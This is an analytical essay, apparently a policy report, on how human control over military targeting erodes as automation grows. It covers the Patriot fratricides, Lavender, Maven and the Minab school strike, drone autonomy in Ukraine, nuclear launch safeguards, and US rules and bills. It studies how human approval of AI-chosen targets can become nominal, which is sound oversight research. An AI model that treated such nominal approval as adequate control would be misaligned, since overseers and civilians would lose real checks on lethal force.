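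Of the five conditions for effective control, the lieutenant clearly had only the authority to refuse. The lieutenant had just a minute to decide, no information except from the machine that had made the mistake, and too little experience to have much reason to doubt it. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery. Published accounts leave some doubt about the stage of control. The British account describes a crew that decided to fire, which suggests stage 2, whereas Hawley traces the accident to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, which is stage 3. The lieutenant's effective control would have been much the same at either stage.

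Commanders then looked for a way to check each target a second time. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This moved the system back towards human control, because there would be no attack if nobody acted. The silence test would therefore have placed the new arrangement at stage 2.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F-18, whose pilot died.

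The director had approved an attack without knowing it. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The new safeguard had made one action mean both "prepare" and "fire", and he intended only the first. The silence test shows whether an attack needs someone to act, but not whether that person understands what the action will do.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile after launch, while that was still possible. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and the board was judging with hindsight. The recommendation treated the director as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failures of a badly designed system.

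The US Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot crews needed specific permission for each shot, and the rule was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army's move to stage 3 was therefore reversible, but reversing it weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm mainly because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

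### Why a reliable system can still fire on friends

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The software could have misjudged a much smaller share of the objects it tracked. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and the software mistakes one flight in 4,000 for a missile. It classifies 99.975 per cent of flights correctly, yet half of its alarms are false. A crew that trusts the software because it is nearly always right will fire on friendly aircraft as often as on enemy missiles.

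Researchers disagree about who could have prevented the accidents. Hawley emphasises the Army's training, its habit of moving people on before they became experts, and its refusal to accept that the system could be wrong. Ding (2024) instead blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. Ding also traces the Vincennes accident to choices by procurement officials and contractors, though he accepts that human error played a part. The two explanations overlap, because Hawley also complains that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and tests it with users only when it is nearly finished. If Ding is right, decisions made years before a crew's members join the Army can deprive them of effective control.

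The Patriot case only partly fits the argument about small steps. Hawley describes the automatic mode as a significant jump, and the crew's switch to it was easy to see. That switch reduced nominal control in one large step. Effective control then declined gradually over the next twelve years, with no further change of stage, as the Army grew more confident, shortened training and used less experienced crews.

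### What supervision did to the operator's job

Bode and Watts argue that as manufacturers upgraded systems across air defence to track more targets and respond faster, operators changed from active controllers into supervisors. They usually had so little to do that it was hard to stay alert, but an emergency overloaded them, because they had only seconds to understand the system's assessment and judge whether it was right. Patriot's battle-management software has more than 3.5 million lines of code, so few operators could know how it reached a particular assessment.

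A major general who asked for help after the 2003 accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to do such a job reliably, and says an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences may fire, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley says officials treat such requirements as met even when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

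The catalogue is better evidence of what machines can do than of how crews use them, because Bode and Watts compiled it from public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and armed forces seldom publish their rules for using automatic modes. They also studied accidents, which reveal weaknesses in human control but not how often crews catch mistakes. In one accident, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. The operator could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode, and therefore what automation contributed.

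Supporters of autonomous air defence reply that its autonomy has stayed within strict limits. The systems fire at particular kinds of object in a restricted area, and a human supervisor can stop them. According to Bode and Watts, even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has treated systems such as Phalanx as unproblematic. Ramos also makes an exception for structured airspace. In more than forty years, Phalanx has not become a weapon that targets people in cities, so one use of stage 3 need not lead to others.

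But the limits on these systems have moved. Armies now also use Phalanx on land, to protect bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. The Patriot's automatic logic went from use at the edge of space to use in airspace full of friendly aircraft. A limit to "incoming threats" also depends on what the system classifies as a threat, and the computer classified the Tornado as one. The objection is therefore a strong reply to the claim that automatic air defence leads to automatic attacks on people, but it is weak evidence that crews have control in practice.

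### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation about AI and targeting on the ground concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published an investigation by journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military rejects central parts of their account.

According to the officers, the military had previously attacked individual militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to establish each person's identity and role. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the military extended these attacks to every member of Hamas's armed wing, which was far too many people to investigate by hand. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random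 sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time and received permission to adopt its lists automatically.

The officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. This check would remove any women listed by mistake but would do almost nothing to protect male civilians. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 1,850 hours at three minutes each. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would not have been militants.

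The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and says its analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that a database existed and that people approved attacks. The number of names, the 20-second figure and the reported permission to adopt the lists automatically come from the officers' testimony.

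If the officers are right, Lavender was at stage 2, with nominal approval and very little effective control, but if the military is right, it was decision support at stage 1. The stage depends on whether analysts started with Lavender's choice or used the database to make their own. Outsiders cannot determine which they did just from knowing that someone approved each attack.

The officers' account fits the idea that steps compound. A broader definition of who could be a target made the list too long to check, the long list created demand for software, and the software's output left little time for each name. The account fits less well with the idea that nobody chose the result, because it says commanders knowingly widened the list and authorised its automatic use. The officers also said the military accepted an expected 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People would have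 had to set such a policy, even if software made it possible. The military says it assesses every strike individually.

### Maven from drone video to target lists

Maven has officially stayed at the advisory stage since 2017, but its advice has expanded from labels on drone video to cover more and more of the decision chain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of its early use in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which increased after the US introduced it. The number and type of attacks may also have changed, so the increase does not show that the software caused the harm. It is still a reason not to assume that better analysis automatically protects civilians.

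On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, reports that US Central Command's chief technology officer later said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. This was the US military's first such statement about particular strikes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from that year that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved in the more than two years since, but by these figures the military was already using it in attacks when human analysts were considerably more accurate.

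Maven later became a single program for planning strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users can plan an attack by clicking, dragging and dropping, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them, according to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to the New York Times (2026). Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

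An officer who once received labelled video might now receive a proposed target, its priority and a suitable weapon. This is closer to stage 2, unless the officer still has options to choose from. Experiments also found that people's ability to take over falls most sharply when automation starts to recommend an action, as it does here.

The pace of attacks explains part of Maven's appeal. The Decoder describes a campaign in which the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites defence analysts who think human planners alone could not have kept up that pace. A high pace does not by itself show that people checked targets poorly, because the number of reviewers and what they could see matter as much as the number of strikes. Ten officers could check 1,000 targets in five hours if they spent three minutes on each, but they would need 50 hours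 if they spent half an hour on each.

According to CSIS, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March 2026. That status normally gives a system a lasting place in budgets and planning, which makes Maven harder to drop, though CSIS also describes the armed services building competing systems of their own. The result of the silence test is the same as in 2017, because there is still no attack if nobody acts on Maven's advice.

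### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. The school stood on or beside a site that American intelligence had recorded as a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

Evidence that the US was responsible is strong. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had pointed to an American strike, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error was probably to blame. But Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the attack, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. An official told KEYT that investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April and that the failures went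 back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

There is also good evidence that outdated intelligence played a role. Particle News, an aggregator, cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016. Maven started in 2017, so the record may have been wrong before Maven existed. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school. Semafor points out that reviewers who never compared old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the record. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school.

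Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike changed over the year. In March, US officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline overstates AI's role, because over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

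These accounts do not necessarily conflict. An analyst could have left a false record in the database years earlier, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer could have approved the recommendation after checking it against the same record. The software would then have spread a human error rather than made a new one. The officer would have had nominal control but no independent information, like the operator in the strike cell who sees only a red box. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted that people approved the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Even if both are right, it is unclear how much the approval could have achieved.

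US forces used AI to help choose targets in Iran, and an American missile very likely hit the school because of outdated intelligence. The claim that Maven recommended the site comes from a press report about a review the Pentagon has not published. It is even harder to know whether a slower process would have saved the children. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at recent images or read the missing note. If the military cut the staff who did such checks while software increased the number of targets, the effects of the two changes would have compounded, as in the worked example of ten steps.

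On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was a serving military official. Their testimony is therefore evidence of informed concern about approval, but it is not an inside account of what happened at Minab.

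Some targeting experts think more automation could prevent similar mistakes. Software could compare every proposed target with a public map and flag it for a person to check again if the map showed a school. This would give the reviewer useful information from outside the military's own database, but it could also make people less careful about schools, clinics and homes that the map does not show.

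### From piloted drones to self-selected targets

Drone warfare in Ukraine began with much more direct human control than modern air defence. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its video, and loses control if the radio link fails. A typical strike also needs people to monitor sensors, prepare the explosive and decide on the attack. CSIS counts three to six people for one drone to hit one target.

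Automatic final approach solves part of this problem. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch, even if the video cuts out. As with the Switchblade 600, the pilot has already chosen the target. Target recognition is a different step, because the software looks for vehicles or people itself. It may only highlight them, or it may choose one and attack.

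| What the drone does | Who selects the target | What happens if the link fails | Stage for selecting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pilot's controls until impact | Pilot | The attack usually fails | No AI |
| Flies the final approach to a marked target | Pilot | The drone continues to that target | No AI |
| Highlights possible targets | Pilot, with the software's help | No new attack starts | 1 |
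| Proposes one target and waits for approval | Software | No new attack starts | 2 |
| Attacks targets it selects unless the pilot cancels | Software | It holds fire or moves to stage 4, depending on its design | 3 |
| Selects and attacks targets without a link | Software | There is no link to lose | 4 |

According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance were routine in Ukraine by 2026. With automatic recognition, the pilot may still decide whether to strike. For *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed several Ukrainian drone companies, all of which said a person always makes the final decision to strike. Companies have a reason to say this to foreign reporters and customers, but they also have a practical reason to leave the decision to a person. A developer at Aero Center, one of the companies, said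 automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone is disputed, partly because "fully autonomous" can describe one attack or an entire mission. In one paper, CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, in which a drone receives a goal, plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. But in the same paper, CSIS calls the Russian V2U drone fully autonomous and says that Russia is already fielding such systems in Ukraine.

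A single attack by the V2U could still be at stage 4, but the CSIS paper does not establish that any has been. To tell, investigators would need to know what the operator had selected before the link failed, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes a similar uncertainty about loitering munitions, which usually attack with human approval, although some appear able to attack without it.

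Software that coordinates drones has also grown in small steps. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas region. It later gained tools for keeping drones out of each other's way, identifying friendly forces, sending messages and analysing live video with AI. Soldiers asked for what they needed, and each addition had an obvious use. None of these tools requires Ukraine to let software choose targets, but a later government that wanted to do so would already have much of the network it needed, like the city in Volokh's example that had already paid for its cameras.

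Besides jamming and labour, the wish to keep people out of danger also pushes militaries towards autonomy. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. The Pentagon has since requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 fiscal year, some 240 times the group's initial budget of $225 million. CSIS urges the US to start experimenting with autonomy now and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". The Pentagon's programme is an open choice to develop more autonomy, so it does not fit the argument that small steps lead to full autonomy without anyone deciding on it. Commanders may still extend the use of autonomy in ways that nobody planned.

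Ukraine's companies have so far automated the functions that keep a drone flying, but not the choice of whom to kill. This is evidence against the claim that each step towards autonomy must lead to the next. But human control is less secure when companies keep it because target recognition is poor than when they keep it on principle. If new software could find nine out of ten camouflaged vehicles, Aero Center's practical reason for keeping the pilot would be much weaker, even if the software still could not tell whether the soldiers beside a vehicle were trying to surrender.

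## Rules meant to stop the movement towards full autonomy

A rule could keep a pilot in charge of each attack even after software can find camouflaged vehicles. The rule might be a fixed line that forbids a particular step, such as launching a missile at a target that no person has approved. It might instead be a flexible standard that requires something like "appropriate levels of human judgment", and somebody must then decide whether a given system meets it.

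Suppose the strike cell's army adopts that fixed line. The countdown becomes illegal, and a trial run would expose any cell that still used one. But the line protects only nominal control, not effective control. As long as a person approves each target, headquarters may still replace the raw video with a map, send forty proposals an hour and lend out the second drone.

With a flexible standard, an inspector could object to all of these changes. But each change is small, so the commander can reply that the remaining judgement is appropriate in the circumstances, and the inspector has no figure to cite in response. A flexible standard may therefore fail to stop any of the changes, whereas a fixed line tends to stop one conspicuous change and allow the less noticeable ones.

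An army could also set a limit based on effective control, for example by requiring operators to catch a minimum share of planted mistakes. Utah's agreement thresholds for medical AI are similar, although they test the AI rather than the doctor who checks it.

### Nuclear launch

The clearest fixed limit concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement by two of the nine nuclear-armed states, and it neither provided for inspections nor defined control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised more broadly to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have not publicly joined either statement. A 2022 North Korean law calls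 for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, but does not specify whether people or machines would launch it.

The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it attached no penalty. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a stricter Senate Armed Services Committee proposal that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the committee's text, software could therefore draft the list of strike options from which a president chooses.

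Another American safeguard may no longer be in force. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework alongside its National Security Memorandum 25. The framework forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which, read literally, includes the framework. The published text of NSPM-11 does not repeat the prohibition, though it orders a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which could include it. Because the prohibition was in executive guidance rather than a statute, a president can remove it without a vote of Congress.

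The Soviet system Perimeter shows how little a fixed limit on autonomy can guarantee. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. According to Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command, and the journalist David Hoffman, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

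Perimeter thus kept a human decision. By the silence test, there would be no launch if the duty officers in the bunker did nothing. But if the leaders in Moscow did nothing, because they were dead or had lost their communications, launch authority would pass to the officers. The officers would have had only the machine's output to tell them what had happened and nobody to ask, and they would have known what was expected of them. Their decision would have met the standard for human control, even though they had hardly any means of telling a real attack from a failure of the sensors and telephone lines.

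Yarynich nevertheless thought the system made nuclear war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning would feel less pressure to launch at once, because he could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. On this view, leaders gave up some control over the final launch in exchange for more time to judge the warning. The argument is reasonable as long as the officers can recognise a false signal.

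Such rules are harder to apply to AI in early warning, because it can operate without any part in the launch decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov had no power to launch missiles. His job was to interpret the system's reports for his superiors, so software could have replaced him without violating the principle that Biden and Xi later affirmed. The broader promise of 2022 would cover his job, because he was informing the decision.

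Better software might have recognised the sunlight, and combining more sensors should reduce false alarms. But even if false alarms become rarer, most alarms can still be false, and people will be more willing to believe them. Suppose a real attack comes once in a thousand years on average and a false alarm once in ten. Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 1 in 11 is real. False alarms would then come once a century on average, so a crew might never have seen one, yet the next alarm would still probably be false. To judge it well, the crew would need a reason for doubt that came from outside the system, as Petrov had.

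### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Many people, even some senior officers, believe that US policy requires a human in the loop for every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) quotes an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons who thought a person had to authorise each engagement, and a four-star general who thought the same about lethal force against people. Directive 3000.09 contained no such rule. It allowed the kind of automatic counter-drone defence that the colonel thought illegal, and exempted it from the special review for autonomous weapons.

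The 2023 revision did not add the rule. Yet in June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop, in which case a Patriot crew in automatic mode is in the loop too. Mistaken beliefs of this kind may hold forces back for a while, since an officer who thinks a weapon is illegal will not ask for one, but only until someone reads the directive.

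The directive's standard is flexible because its key word, "appropriate", has no fixed meaning. A 2018 US government paper explained that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgement over the use of force means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. An officer who studies the valley, sets a time limit and launches a drone that nobody can recall could therefore meet the standard.

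The directive's procedures are more specific. An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces may use it. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and test it again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". These rules make it harder to move from stage 2 to stage 3 but do not prevent it. Most changes within stage 2 do not need the senior review because the weapon remains semi-autonomous.

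Retraining makes the review requirement difficult to design. An image model for the strike cell might need new training pictures every month, as the enemy changes its camouflage. Sending every version back to three senior officials would keep the cell's software permanently out of date. In 2022 CSIS suggested that the officials instead approve the process for making and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would need another review. That is sensible for updates that teach the model to recognize new camouflage. But it also means approving a long series of small changes at once, so somebody should set a limit on how much the system may change in total.

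Outsiders can hardly tell how well the review works. CSIS found that by 2022 no part of the department had attempted it, and took this as the strongest proof of its rigour. But developers might equally have avoided the review by designing weapons to qualify as semi-autonomous or to fit an exemption. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that after the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had been through the review. Congress has since required an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver and of any change to the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

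### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December the department had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy. The department may have finished an update or briefed Congress without announcing it.

The memorandum favours faster adoption, telling agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and supply the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A strike cell at stage 3 could meet that definition. A cell at stage 4 that reviewed its attacks the next morning and corrected the software might also meet it, because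 the definition does not require anyone to be able to stop an attack before it does harm.

NSPM-11 also orders a review of the directive every year. Until now the department has issued two main versions, in 2012 and 2023. Annual reviews could close gaps sooner, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions can make an AI policy outdated in six months. But each review is also a chance to loosen a requirement slightly, so each one should compare the new text with the 2012 original and report how many attacks now go ahead without a person's approval.

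The department is meanwhile building an organisation for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November under which the new headquarters would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command would bring scattered drone programmes under a single four-star officer. A full combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. Setting up the command creates careers, budgets and training schools that depend on autonomy. These make later steps easier to take and harder to reverse, even though setting it up does not itself move any weapon from one stage to another. The headquarters could also keep a single record of tests and accidents across all the services, if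 it is given that job.

### The bills in Congress

The Senate committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would turn parts of the directive into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements. According to Liang, systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

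These requirements mostly protect stage 3. A drone that nobody can reach would have difficulty meeting a rule that operators must be able to intervene, unless the Pentagon could read the rule as applying only while the link works. A countdown would easily meet the same rule. The rule on records could help where approval does not. If the strike cell's software had to record why it selected each lorry, investigators could tell whether the operator had ignored a warning or never received one. Another provision, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, whose loss helps make a step hard to reverse.

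O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. But "responsibility" can be weaker than authority. Blaming Patriot's tactical director for the loss of the F-18 gave him no more control over the launcher. The same Senate draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Testing would depend on an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds.

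Small differences in wording could change which weapons the rules cover. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets. Another Senate bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" them without a person. Because the bill uses "or" instead of "and", a weapon that only picked out possible targets for its operator could count as autonomous. The bill would then cover many systems at stages 1 and 2, along with some fairly harmless ones, such as a missile that tracks the lorry its operator has marked.

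The House version is lighter. It would require the Pentagon to revise its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more to the department's discretion. The House Armed Services Committee called this section an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole defence bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day and still differed. The Senate committee's announcement does not mention the rules on autonomous weapons, and those rules remain proposals until Congress passes a final text. The bill also promotes autonomy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on operational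 autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and another on a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, limits that the law did not set. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that could endanger national security, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued in March.

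Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. But he said current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. On surveillance, the company feared that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, faster than the law could adapt.

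The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Elected leaders answer to voters, unlike a company's executives. A force that had planned around one model would also be vulnerable if the supplier objected during a war. Even a commander who had no ethical dispute with the supplier could reasonably want assurance that nobody outside the chain of command can switch the software off.

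If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about current practice than about who could change it later. The Pentagon's intention could change with a new secretary or a new war, whereas a contractual limit would have forced the department to negotiate a change that might otherwise have happened through small steps. Such a limit also lets a private company refuse a democratic government, which is a poor long-term arrangement even for people who like this particular refusal. A statute would avoid that objection, but Congress had not passed one.

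Anthropic's restriction was also narrow. It applied only to full autonomy, so the military could still use the company's model with Maven in the war with Iran, where people approved the attacks. The contract allowed this use, which was already influencing thousands of strikes, and blocked one that the department said it did not want. The two sides may have defined autonomous weapons differently, since Just Security traces part of the wider argument to disagreement about what counts as one.

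NSPM-11 favours the Pentagon in the dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording leaves some room for a company that states its limits openly at the start and never interferes with a system in use, but few suppliers will want to test that.

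### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system carries out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group also proposes a certification scheme that would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before winning a contract.

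The evidence for five seconds comes partly from a 2017 driving study by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were going. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The group concludes that people cannot build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven, and calls five seconds a deliberately conservative minimum.

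Placing cars on a road is much easier than deciding whether to destroy a vehicle. The participants knew that every shape was a car, and nobody was trying to fool them. An operator in the strike cell has to notice that the tubes are irrigation pipes, check for people nearby and consider whether the software might be wrong. A proper check there takes three minutes, and five seconds is less than 3 per cent of that. Even the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported spending on each name from Lavender is four times the proposed minimum.

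The group's own account of Patriot also undermines the five-second rule. The group argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because the operator cannot understand and override a recommendation in time. A five-second rule would permit such engagements. The group acknowledges that five seconds is the lower limit of what might work, and that operators also need training, a clear interface and a culture that expects people to question the machine.

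A statute that sets a minimum time would also have to specify what happens when the time runs out. The system is at stage 2 if the missile waits for approval and at stage 3 if it launches without it. The group presumably intends the missile to wait, since it wants people in the loop. The statute would also have to specify whether the operator gets five seconds for each target or five seconds for all of them. If ten proposals appear together and their five-second clocks run at the same time, the operator has an average of half a second for each.

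The exemptions make sense, because a five-second pause would leave some short-range air defences only about one second to fire. But they also remove most of the cases in which a five-second pause is hard to allow. In an attack on a parked lorry, almost any countdown would satisfy the rule.

The rule would mainly affect drones that nobody can reach. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot give an operator five seconds to act, or any time at all, so it could not start a lethal attack on a target of its own choosing without a waiver. The exact number of seconds hardly matters for these drones. The useful part is the requirement that somebody be able to act before the attack, and Congress could write that directly, with a longer minimum for targets that are not about to move or fire. How much the rule restrained anyone would then depend on how often commanders used the waiver, since jamming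 is the usual reason to want one and is normal in modern battle.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, its members agreed to start developing rules. The agreement followed 13 years of discussion, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

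Most proposals use a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, usually those that cannot be used in line with the law of war or that people cannot control. The second allows the rest, but limits their targets and the area and time in which they operate, and sets the supervision they need. The prohibitions are fixed but the second tier is mostly flexible standards, so governments that support this approach can still want very different treaties.

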